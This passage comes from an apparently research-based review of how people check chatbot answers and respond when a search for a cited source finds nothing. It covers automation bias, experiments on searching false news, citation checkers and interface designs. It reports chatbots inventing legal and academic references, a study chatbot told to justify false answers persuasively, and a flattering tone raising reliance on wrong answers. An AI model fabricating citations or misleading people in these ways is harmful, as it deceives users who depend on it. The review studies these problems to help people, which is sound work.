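This is strong evidence against the idea that people generally excuse a machine's failures. These participants lowered their trust when they recognised a failure, like the students in the study by Dzindolet and colleagues, who came to distrust an aid after seeing it make errors. It is less certain that this loss of trust protects people outside the laboratory. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists exposure to failures among several remedies that have had little success, and Manzey and colleagues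 note that their experiment compressed a process that normally takes months or years into a few hours.

### From a contradiction to an empty search

In the capsule, the readings contradicted the wrong diagnosis outright, so anyone who followed the aid had made a mistake. But the student's failure to find the article is ambiguous. If her search had poor coverage, she can reasonably go on believing that the article exists, and that would not be automation bias.

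The experiments make it more plausible that people check without taking in the result. If trained engineering students can open a reading that shows a low flow and report a normal one, a tired student could scroll through a list of similar titles and think she has seen the one she wanted. But she would then believe her search had succeeded. A "no results" page is much harder to misread, so inattention probably explains less of what people do after an empty search. It might explain more when a check turns up a contradiction that is harder to notice, such as a journal issue with a different article on the cited pages.

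Discounting, though, is probably more common after an empty search than it was in the capsule. The man who knowingly followed the aid set aside readings that ruled out its diagnosis, with no clear reason to do so. The student has a good reason, because searches do miss real articles. The participants would also have found it harder than the student would to blame their own lack of skill. Reichenbach and colleagues explain in their earlier report of the same experiment that everyone had to pass a test of diagnosing faults by hand before taking part. We therefore can't use the figure of one in 11 to predict how often people explain away an empty search.

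The drop in trust after a failure may not carry over to the student's case either. Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops: good advice gradually raises trust and reduces checking, while failures lower trust and encourage checking. The second loop starts only if the person realises the machine has failed. In the capsule, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. The student has no such alarm, so if she excuses the empty search, the second loop does not start.

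None of these experiments found that a failed check raised trust above its starting level. Trust in the capsule's aid rose above that level only while its diagnoses kept proving correct.

### Tests with language models

Research on chatbots has seldom separated people who do not check an answer from those who check but miss the error, or who notice it and discount it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle false answers from AI, and distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding in verifying it and relying on it. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine doubt. When fewer people follow a wrong answer, researchers often infer that more people doubted or checked it, without having observed either.

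*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the student's situation. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of what they thought of that answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

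In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. When the doctors saw no support for the AI in the sources, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported the AI, they kept it in only 8 of 23. So the doctors who gave up a correct answer had usually read the evidence as supporting the AI, rather than noticing a lack of support and dismissing it.

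The doctors sometimes followed the AI after finding no support for its answer. They switched to its answer in 17 of the 50 cases where they had been wrong, the AI was right, and they saw no supporting source. But they switched to right answers much more often than to wrong ones, which suggests that many of them recognised a good answer rather than discounted a failed check. Their medical knowledge gave them another way to judge the claim, which the student lacks if all she has is a reference.

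The difference between 23 of 25 and 8 of 23 doesn't prove that apparent support changed the doctors' minds. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, and a doctor who already found the AI persuasive may have read its sources more generously. The study also doesn't separate sources that didn't address the point from sources that contradicted the AI, since "does not support" could mean either.

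A smaller piece of evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which participants thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One said their confidence fell when some of the links ChatGPT supplied did not open or did not contain relevant information. The student reacted in the opposite way, perhaps partly because the student chose where to search and can blame that choice, whereas these links came from ChatGPT itself. Even when participants checked sources, their final answer agreed with a wrong one from ChatGPT in 4 of 30 instances.

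In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they worked with a chatbot that gave false information. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. In the trip-planning task, people who relied heavily on the false information often pasted whole paragraphs without editing them, which looks like a failure to check. In the ranking task, a cluster of nine people instead paused for a long time, typed and deleted a question to the chatbot, and then accepted its answer.

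That hesitation suggests that they had doubts. But Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to justify its false ranking convincingly when anyone asked, so when these participants questioned it, its answers could only reinforce the error. We can't tell from the log whether they had noticed a specific mistake and then accepted the chatbot's justification, or had only felt vaguely unsure. To find out, the experimenters would have had to stop them at that moment and ask, as Manzey and colleagues did.

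Other recent experiments cover parts of the question. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with an AI's help, and in 38 of them (about 7 percent) the expert abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. The rate among wrong suggestions must have been higher, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. The AI was a pathology tool, not a chatbot. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) tracked people's eyes during a simulated rescue. With a language model to advise them, participants looked less at the scene and more at the chat window, and novices shifted their attention more than experts did. Eye tracking can show whether people looked at something, but they may look without taking it in, as some of the students in the capsule did.

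Asking people whether they check is even less informative. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verify a chatbot's output, 51 percent said they verify it selectively, and 11 percent said they never do. The 11 people in the first capsule experiment who opened every reading and still followed the aid could truthfully have said they had checked.

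In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded the web pages that 199 people visited while answering six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some participants always checked and others never did, and this depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the particular answer. One question asked which global investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund for India. The correct answer was "none", but the chatbot's wrong answer was BlackRock. Anyone who tried to confirm that answer would probably have found plenty about BlackRock and nothing about the fund. Researchers could use questions like this to study directly how people respond when a check finds nothing.

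## Whether searching raises or lowers belief in false answers

A search for BlackRock's supposed India fund turns up pages about BlackRock, which could make the chatbot's false answer seem more or less likely. Experiments have found that searching can have either effect.

### Looking up false news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants read news articles and judged each article's central claim to be either true or false/misleading, or said they couldn't tell. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct. Two experiments randomly assigned some participants to search online before judging. In the other three, participants rated an article, searched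 online, and rated it again.

| Experiment | Articles | Comparison | Rise in the share who called a false article true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | Searchers and non-searchers | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | Before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Three to five months old | Before and after searching | 6.6 points |
| 4 | New, about COVID-19 | Before and after searching | 6.7 points |
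| 5 | Up to 72 hours old | Searchers and non-searchers | 10.7 points |

An earlier draft of the paper, *Do Your Own Research*, reports that 30 percent of the non-searchers in the first experiment believed a false article, so searching made people about a fifth more likely to believe one. In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of the participants who had correctly called an article false switched to true after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false.

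In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their top ten Google results. Aslett and colleagues rated the sites using NewsGuard, a service whose journalists score news sites for reliability. When at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable sites, searchers were more likely than non-searchers to believe the false article. Searchers whose links all came from very reliable sites were about as likely to believe it as non-searchers.

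The results depended partly on what people typed. One false article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that put "engineered" before "famine", 63 percent returned at least one unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Aslett and colleagues call this falling into a data void, where a search turns up low-quality pages that support the story. Across all the false articles, 77 percent of searches that used the headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches.

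This doesn't prove that poor results caused the false beliefs, because the researchers did not randomly assign the results. People with less digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline, and they might have believed the article anyway. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed the search logs from the fifth experiment. Searches that ended in belief involved fewer queries on average (1.53, compared with 1.82), and those queries shared more words with the headline. However, only about 30 percent of the pages in the results had a NewsGuard score, so most of what participants saw had no quality rating.

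We can be more confident that belief rose than about why it rose. Still, in the fifth experiment 62 percent of the people assigned to search dropped out, compared with 20 percent of the others, and those who stayed may have been unusual. The fact-checkers also disagreed fairly often, and the effect was weaker for the articles they most agreed were false. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* reports the same rise from a series of preregistered experiments, but it may not be an independent replication because it may share data with the study by Aslett and colleagues.

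Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the fifth, so searching seems to have made people more likely to believe an article whether or not it was true.

### Looking up false chatbot answers

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that search results made people less likely to believe false answers. They used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write true answers to 54 questions, along with versions containing minor or major errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, each of 560 participants rated the accuracy of three true answers, three with minor errors and three with major errors.

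The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw only the questions and answers. The second also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third had a search box with a query already typed in and ran the search themselves. The table shows the average accuracy ratings.

| Group | True answers | Answers with minor errors | Answers with major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
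| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participants ran the search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both groups with search results rated false answers lower than the control group did, by 0.30 to 0.38 standard deviations. Participants who ran the search also rated true answers higher. The gap between their ratings of true answers and of answers with major errors was 1.53 points, compared with 0.97 in the control group. Searching therefore made them better at distinguishing true answers from false ones, rather than more likely to believe answers in general.

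Even so, both groups with search results rated the answers with minor errors about 3.4 out of 5, above the midpoint of the scale. The results usually contained the correct answer, but many participants either missed the error or didn't think it mattered much.

Nahar and colleagues also report that people who searched for themselves felt more confident in their ratings. The difference was clearest for true answers, where their confidence averaged 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.91 in the control group. For false answers, the difference was not statistically significant.

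The participants who searched for themselves left 97 percent of the queries as the researchers had typed them. About half of the search results included an AI-generated response, so many participants were partly checking one AI's answer against another's.

At the end, participants rated the chatbot itself on five qualities, including competence and reliability. The average was 3.55 in the control group and about 3.3 in both groups with search results. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so participants had good reason to give a lower rating. The rating also included likability and willingness to use the chatbot again, so the extra reading may also have lowered it by making the chatbot less pleasant to use.

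### What there was to find

The two teams probably got opposite results mainly because different information was available for their participants to find. Nahar and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that covers many popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum. They left out polarising and obscure topics. For about 91 percent of the questions, the search results contained at least one correct answer. In most of the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, participants looked up new stories that fact-checkers had often published nothing about yet.

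However, heavy news coverage of COVID-19 during the fourth experiment didn't stop searching from raising belief in false articles about it. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. Its 104 participants rated the content of misleading videos at 2.2 for credibility before an internet search and 1.9 afterwards. This may be because other sources had already corrected the claims in the videos, while the claims in the articles were new. A search probably has to find a page about the particular claim to lower belief in it, and most false stories never get a fact-check. That may be why searching still raised belief when the articles were several months old.

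The wording of the queries also differed. Some news readers searched for the false headline itself, which favours pages that repeat it, and ended up on unreliable sites. Nahar and colleagues prevented this mistake by supplying a neutral question, such as "Can spicy food cause ulcers?", that doesn't favour either answer. Their participants might have done worse if they had pasted the chatbot's false answers into the search.

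If the physiotherapy student searches for whether ice baths slow tendon healing, she may find research that supports or contradicts the chatbot. If she searches for the exact title of an invented article, she will probably find nothing, because an invented reference seldom appears anywhere else. False news stories are easier to find because low-quality sites often copy them from one another. The rise in belief that Aslett and colleagues measured probably depends on this copying, so we can't assume that searching for the title would have the same effect.

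### When the search finds nothing

No published experiment appears to report people's belief in a claim before and after a search that found nothing about it. Participants who looked up false news stories often found support for them, while those who looked up chatbot answers usually found a correction.

Aslett and colleagues asked participants about the best evidence they had found. Participants could answer "I did not find evidence about this claim", but the paper doesn't report how strongly those who chose this answer believed the article. We can't infer this from the overall rise either. For example, if a fifth of the participants in the second experiment found nothing, and the share of them who believed the article fell by 10 points, a rise of 11.4 points among everyone else would be enough to produce the overall rise of 7.1.

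The instructions also told participants who couldn't find evidence from a source they trusted to look for the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". Some people who would otherwise have found nothing may therefore have found weak support. The researchers found similar effects in a sixth experiment with different instructions, but that doesn't show what people believe when they give up without finding any evidence.

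Aslett and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers may be able to compare the two ratings given by people who reported finding nothing. The comparison would be useful but hard to interpret, because some participants may have said they found nothing to avoid the work of searching. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge in a later draft that they couldn't verify who had searched in the first four experiments.

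The data from Nahar and colleagues might allow a cleaner comparison. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, and for five of the 54 questions, the three search results they supplied contained no correct answer. Ratings of false answers to those five questions could therefore show what happens when a search fails to correct an error. However, the group given search results would provide only about 100 such ratings, and some of the results may have contained a wrong answer, which participants could have taken as support.

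Elsweiler and colleagues also ran a new experiment, in which 200 people could search while judging a misleading article. About 59 percent recognised that it was misleading, 31 percent believed it and the rest couldn't tell. They don't give separate figures for people who found nothing, and the experiment had no control group without access to search.

### Who checks a chatbot's answer

Researchers also need to know who searches. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether participants opened a page. They were more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and less likely if they trusted chatbots. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so what participants found may also have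 affected their trust.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more likely to choose the correct answer. The researchers had picked the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading answers in search results, so a search could easily turn up support for the error, as with the false news stories. Yazan and colleagues think that participants also took the chatbot's answer as their starting point and often stopped searching once a single source agreed with it.

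Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using them to check answers. The evidence for that advice is weak. The advantage was not statistically significant when the chatbot was wrong, which is when a check matters most. Individual participants were also no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual, so the people who used these tools may have been better at the task to begin with.

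The experiment also varied the chatbot's manner. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, while others got a warm one that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" The warm chatbot didn't detectably change how often people checked its answers. But when the warm chatbot was wrong, people's odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high as with the neutral one. Their accuracy was not significantly lower, perhaps because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one.

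Yazan and colleagues suggest that a warm tone sways people when their sources conflict. This is only a plausible interpretation, because they recorded which pages participants opened but not what participants read there. If it is right, a warm tone could affect how people interpret what they find without making them less likely to check. It might also make them more forgiving when they find nothing, but the experiment didn't test that, and it measured the effect of warmth on reliance rather than trust.

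### Citations that people don't open

Only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from the chatbot's links. This suggests that a citation can influence many people who never see the cited page. People may follow citations more often when there isn't a web search button right beside the chatbot, as there was here.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues gave people chatbot answers with zero, one, or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations reported lower trust.

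A person who opens a random citation will usually find nothing about the claim, so opening one is close to a check that finds nothing, which other experiments leave out. But participants chose whether to check. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to click, so low trust may have led to the click, rather than the click lowering trust. To tell which happened, researchers would have to record people's trust first and then randomly assign some of them to open a citation.

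*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, also found that links raised trust, this time in a randomised experiment with a large, nationally representative US sample. Links raised trust even when they were wrong or invented. Participants with more trust in AI search clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. Clicking is therefore not a reliable sign of doubt, and the number of clicks may be a poor measure of how carefully people checked.

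Citations raise trust before anyone checks them, so the measured effect of a failed search depends on what researchers compare. Suppose the student would have rated the claim about ice baths at 60 without a reference. The reference raises her rating to 70, and failing to find the article lowers it to 65. A researcher who compares her with someone who never saw a reference would find that she trusts the claim more, although the failed search lowered her trust. An invented citation can therefore increase trust overall, even if every failed search reduces it a little.

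### Whether trust holds, recovers or rises

In the fifth news experiment, people who saw only very reliable sites believed false articles about as often as people who didn't search. This is the best sign that trust may not fall after a search that finds nothing about the claim, because some of these people may have found only accurate reporting on the general subject. Someone who searched for "famine" could have read about real food shortages without learning whether anyone had engineered one. But others may have found a correction and still believed the article, or found support for it on a reliable site. We can't tell how many did each.

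None of these experiments tested whether trust recovers after someone explains a failed search. The before-and-after news experiments ended once people had rated the news after searching, and Nahar and colleagues asked for only one accuracy rating per answer. The evidence on recovery therefore comes mainly from older experiments with automated aids, in which people had seen the aid make mistakes.

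Good evidence shows that belief in a false claim can rise above its starting level after a search. In the second, third and fourth news experiments, the same people believed the article more after searching than before, but no group rated it twice without searching. The first and fifth had a randomly assigned comparison group but no earlier rating. Each design makes up for a weakness in the other, so searching probably caused the rise. But people often found pages that seemed to support the claim, and nobody has shown that belief rises when they find nothing.

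The news experiments also measured belief in an article's claim, not trust in the outlet that published it. Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate the chatbot as a whole, and those who saw search results rated it lower. If the student thinks more highly of her chatbot after an empty search, she is reacting in the opposite way from those participants, but most of their searches had found the right answer.

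## How interfaces can make an empty search informative

The student sees the same empty results page whether the chatbot invented the article or the library's databases don't hold it. To help her, an interface has to make the two situations look different. Researchers have mostly tested designs with the broader aim of stopping people from accepting wrong answers. A design can do that just by making people suspicious of everything, including articles that exist.

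### Telling people to check

In May 2025, Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, a US non-profit, surveyed 1,503 US adults about AI mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70 percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about whether they check its output, 669 (75 percent) said they do at least some of the time. They make up 45 percent of everyone surveyed.

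About a quarter of those who answered said they compare the output with other sources. Eleven percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which would not help with a plausible reference to a 1994 article.

Respondents also highlighted phrases they found helpful or unhelpful in sample messages. The general warning "AI can make mistakes" received 1.5 positive marks for every negative one, compared with 4 for "Verify the results". But some people wanted to know what verifying involves. One wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check."

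The student has already tried to verify the result, and the advice gives her nothing to do when a check neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. She may even conclude that she failed at a simple task the chatbot set her. In Skitka's flight simulator, the word "Verify" made no detectable difference to commission errors. A more useful message would name the next step, such as opening the journal's contents page for the cited volume or sending the reference to a librarian.

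### Full text, passages and explanations

An interface can give people material to check answers against instead of telling them to check. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of material in an experiment with 162 US adults. Participants judged 15 answers about details such as where a study took place or what it found. An AI had supposedly extracted the answers from three popular science articles about threatened animals, and about 30 percent were wrong.

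The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of 54. The first had the full article as a PDF, the second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and the third read a language model's explanation of the answer. I calculated the error rates in the table's fourth and fifth rows from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30 percent of answers were wrong.

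| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
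| Trust in the AI's answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because most answers were correct and people who accept nearly everything do well on those. But the group with explanations was significantly worse at detecting wrong answers than either other group. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Even so, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A model instructed to argue both sides might have misled people less, which Irons and colleagues suggest testing.

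Participants who saw the explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the PDF or the passages, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than those participants did. The researchers measured trust only once, at the end, so this is a difference between groups, not a rise in anyone's trust.

In this experiment, the passages most resemble a search with limited coverage. Someone who finds no mention of drones in the whole article can conclude that the article doesn't mention them, but someone who reads only three paragraphs can't, because the support may be in a fourth. Participants with passages seem to have rejected more correct answers than those with the full article, perhaps because they took missing support as evidence of an error, which is the opposite of the student's mistake. Irons and colleagues also suspect that people preferred to reject an answer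 when the passages were insufficient, though they call this speculation.

The differences were largest for lists and summaries, whose support may be spread across an article. For simple facts, such as a location, showing passages saved time without a detectable loss of accuracy. An interface could therefore show passages first, along with how much of the article they cover and a link to the rest. The participants were members of the public with little stake in the answers, so professionals might behave differently.

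### Stating what a search covered

All of these participants had a source to read. The student first needs to know whether her source exists, which requires knowing what her search covered.

Lawyers can check citations with a free service from Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener. The service finds the citations in a block of text and looks them up in a database of about 18.1 million, according to *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. If a correctly formatted citation has no match, the service returns "Citation not found". Citations beyond the limit of 250 per request get a different code, so a programmer can tell a lookup that found no match from one that never ran. But the "Citation not found" reply doesn't include an estimate of how often the service misses real cases like the one cited.

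Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, encountered this problem while testing CiteCheck AI, a commercial checker that uses CourtListener. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), he describes adding a couple of invented citations to one of his old appellate briefs. The checker caught them, but it also gave the same "invalid" message for some real cases because the brief identified those cases only by a Westlaw number. Ambrogi was happy to accept these false alarms for the sake of caution, though someone without Westlaw may have no easy way to resolve them.

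Free Law Project says CourtListener covers more than 99.9 percent of published precedential decisions in the US. If a lookup missed only one in a thousand such cases, an empty result should lower a user's confidence that a case exists from 90 percent to about 1 percent. If the database never includes a certain kind of Westlaw number, an empty result for one should leave that confidence at 90 percent. A checker that prints the same message in both situations leaves out what the user most needs to know, which is how much the empty result should change their confidence.

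A database can also contain a decision that a citation search won't find. Palin (2026) explains in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* that CourtListener's books from Harvard's law library end in 2018. Since then, CourtListener has collected new opinions from court websites, which usually post them before they have an official volume and page number. Free Law Project is now scanning the later books to fill the gap. Schwartz cited "Varghese" to a 2019 volume, which falls in this period.

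In Canada, a failed search for a court case is easier to interpret. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that CanLII, a free database, includes judgments from all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. A Canadian tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

A good checker would report which databases it searched, how complete they are for this kind of item, and what it found at the cited volume and page. For the student, the first two parts might read: "We searched two indexes. They contain 4 of the 10 articles we know this journal published in 1994." If those 10 articles are representative, her search had at most a 40 percent chance of finding the article if it exists, and her confidence that it exists should fall only from 90 to 84 percent.

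The checker could produce such a figure by automating the student's test with five known titles. The figure would have to cover that specific journal and period, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people use a coverage statement well. A low coverage figure might give them a better excuse to stop looking, though the excuse would be true. Even if they did stop, the third part of the report, which describes what is on the cited page, could often settle whether the citation is correct.

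### Finding out what is on the cited page

In his *Mata* order, Castel names the real decisions that appear at nine false citations to printed law reports. Two of the invented cases had the same names as real decisions published elsewhere.

| Case as cited | Volume and page cited | What is actually there |
|---|---|---|
| Varghese | 925 F.3d 1339 | *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins on page 1291 |
| Miller | 174 F.3d 366 | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, which begins on page 352 |
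| Petersen | 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, which begins on that page |
| Holliday | 738 F.2d 1153 | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, which begins on that page |
| General Wire Spring | 556 F.2d 713 | *United States v. Clerkley*, which begins on page 709 |
| Hyatt | 92 F.3d 1074 | Two brief orders in other cases |
| Zaunbrecher | 772 F.3d 1278 | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life*, which begins on page 1269 |
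| Zicherman | 516 F.3d 1237 | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, which begins on page 1235 |
| BDC 56 | 330 B.R. 466 | *In re 652 West 160th*, which begins on page 455 |

For all nine, as for "Varghese", a search finds nothing, but looking up the volume and page reveals a contradiction that a gap in the database can't explain.

Only three of the nine citations give a page where another decision begins. A tool that matches only opening pages would find a conflicting case for those three and report the other six as not found. To identify the conflict in all nine, it also needs the last page of each decision. When Ambrogi ran the *Mata* filing through CiteCheck AI, the tool flagged every invented case in about 50 seconds. It could not find some of the citations, while others led to a case with a different name.

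A citation can also lead to the wrong case because someone garbled a reference to a real one. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe a brief, written before chatbots were common, that cited *Vela v. City of Houston* to volume 216 instead of 276. A checker should therefore also search by case name. A typing mistake could explain one wrong volume number, but it is unlikely to explain nine wrong citations in a single set of documents.

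Searching only by name can mislead too. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision, and *In re BDC 56* is a real appeals court decision. According to Castel, neither discusses the bankruptcy rule for which the invented versions were cited. A user who found one of them might think the search had confirmed the citation, apart from a small error in the numbers.

The checker can do the same for the student's article if it has the journal's contents pages. It could report that pages 211 to 218 of the cited volume belong to an article about knee braces. If it doesn't have the contents of that volume, it should report that, because a librarian with the printed journal could then check the citation in minutes.

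### How often citation checkers are wrong

Existing checkers for academic references raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. The researchers had verified 71 by hand and found problems with the other 33, ranging from wrong details to works they could not verify.

| Checker | Real references wrongly flagged, of 71 | Problem references missed, of 33 |
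|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 34 | 2 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 | 15 |
| Hallucinator | 28 | 4 |
| HalRef | 53 | 9 |
| RefChecker | 36 | 1 |

RefChecker missed the fewest problems but flagged half of the good references. If those rates applied to the student's article, a flag should lower her belief that it exists from 90 percent to about 82 percent, and a pass should raise it above 99 percent. These are rough figures from a very small test, and not every problem reference is invented. Still, they suggest that users should give a pass from this tool much more weight than a flag.

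Many false alarms come from the way checkers read documents. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) corrects his own earlier finding that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. His software had extracted the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them. None of the 939 citations it classified as phantoms was fabricated. When he read the references from the papers' source files instead, he found 13 fabrications among 9,012 scholarly references, or 0.14 percent.

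İlter's new method labels references that a search did not find separately from those the software could not check. Even after a second round of searching, "not found" was a poor sign of fabrication. He judged only seven of the 138 "not found" references to be fabricated. Most of the rest were real papers, or items such as blog posts and technical reports that scholarly indexes often omit.

His checks also missed fabrications that closely resembled real work. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications with invented authors or altered titles, and two of those nine had the correct identifier for the paper they distorted. A user who followed the identifier would find a real paper on the right subject. An interface should therefore show the matching record beside the reference, instead of just a green tick, so that the user can compare the authors and title.

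Some checkers use a language model to search several sources before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors, but only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8 percent of the errors, and 76.1 percent of its flags were correct.

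The test also included 132 correct citations for which a CourtListener lookup returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations through other searches and left 33 undecided. "Undecided" is a useful verdict for a citation that nobody can check with free sources, provided the interface shows the user that verdict instead of a warning.

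This thoroughness takes time. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt and repeated a citation lookup in 39.7 percent of excerpts. The repeated lookups added little information, as with the student repeating the same search.

### Showing the model's uncertainty

A chatbot could also show its confidence in a claim before the user searches. This would give the user a better starting belief, though it would not reveal how good the search was. If the student had started at 60 percent instead of 90, the same empty search would have left her at 29 percent instead of 71. This works only if the displayed confidence matches how often the chatbot is right and the user understands it.

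A confidence percentage can be hard to interpret. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight AI users discussed possible designs. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence would mean "you double-checked, you verified", so there would be no need to check again. If that user searched and found nothing, they would probably have more reason to blame their search, because they would believe the chatbot had already searched.

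Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with various signs of confidence, with sources, or with neither. The signs and sources had small effects on people's first impressions, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The student doesn't learn this from an empty search, so a misleading first impression could last longer.

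Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

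People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information. Those who saw scores for each step did not agree more, but they made fewer web searches and opened fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were hard. People may therefore rely on a display that was meant to help them check, instead of checking, and those who don't search will never get an empty result.

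Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes, in its review of earlier work, how even accurate scores don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. If ten references each have an accurate score of 80 percent, about two of them should be false, and the user still has to look them up to find out which.

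### Showing several answers that disagree

A model that has learned a reference well should give it consistently, while made-up references may differ each time, like the titles chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation. An interface that showed several answers side by side would expose these fabrications without a search. It would work less well if the answers came from different models and only one had learned an obscure article, because the real reference would then look like the odd one out.

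People notice when answers conflict but don't always act on it. In the first study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, some participants lost confidence when ChatGPT changed its answer, and some gained confidence when it repeated itself. Yet participants changed their own answer in only three of the 47 cases where they answered the same question again with more help from ChatGPT. A repeated answer is also weak evidence, since a model can make the same mistake twice.

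*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested advice from panels of AIs. Participants answered first, then saw the AIs' predictions and could revise their answers. With a panel of three, participants switched more often when the AIs agreed. When the AIs disagreed, participants were more likely to keep a correct initial answer, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Disagreement made them rely less on the majority but did not reliably help them decide who was correct.

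Disagreement can also lead people to reject good advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams worked with two AIs. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched answers only 45 percent of the time, even if one AI was right. If one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams failed to take correct advice more often, 64.5 percent of the time. A student who wants the article to exist could similarly side with whichever chatbot says it does.

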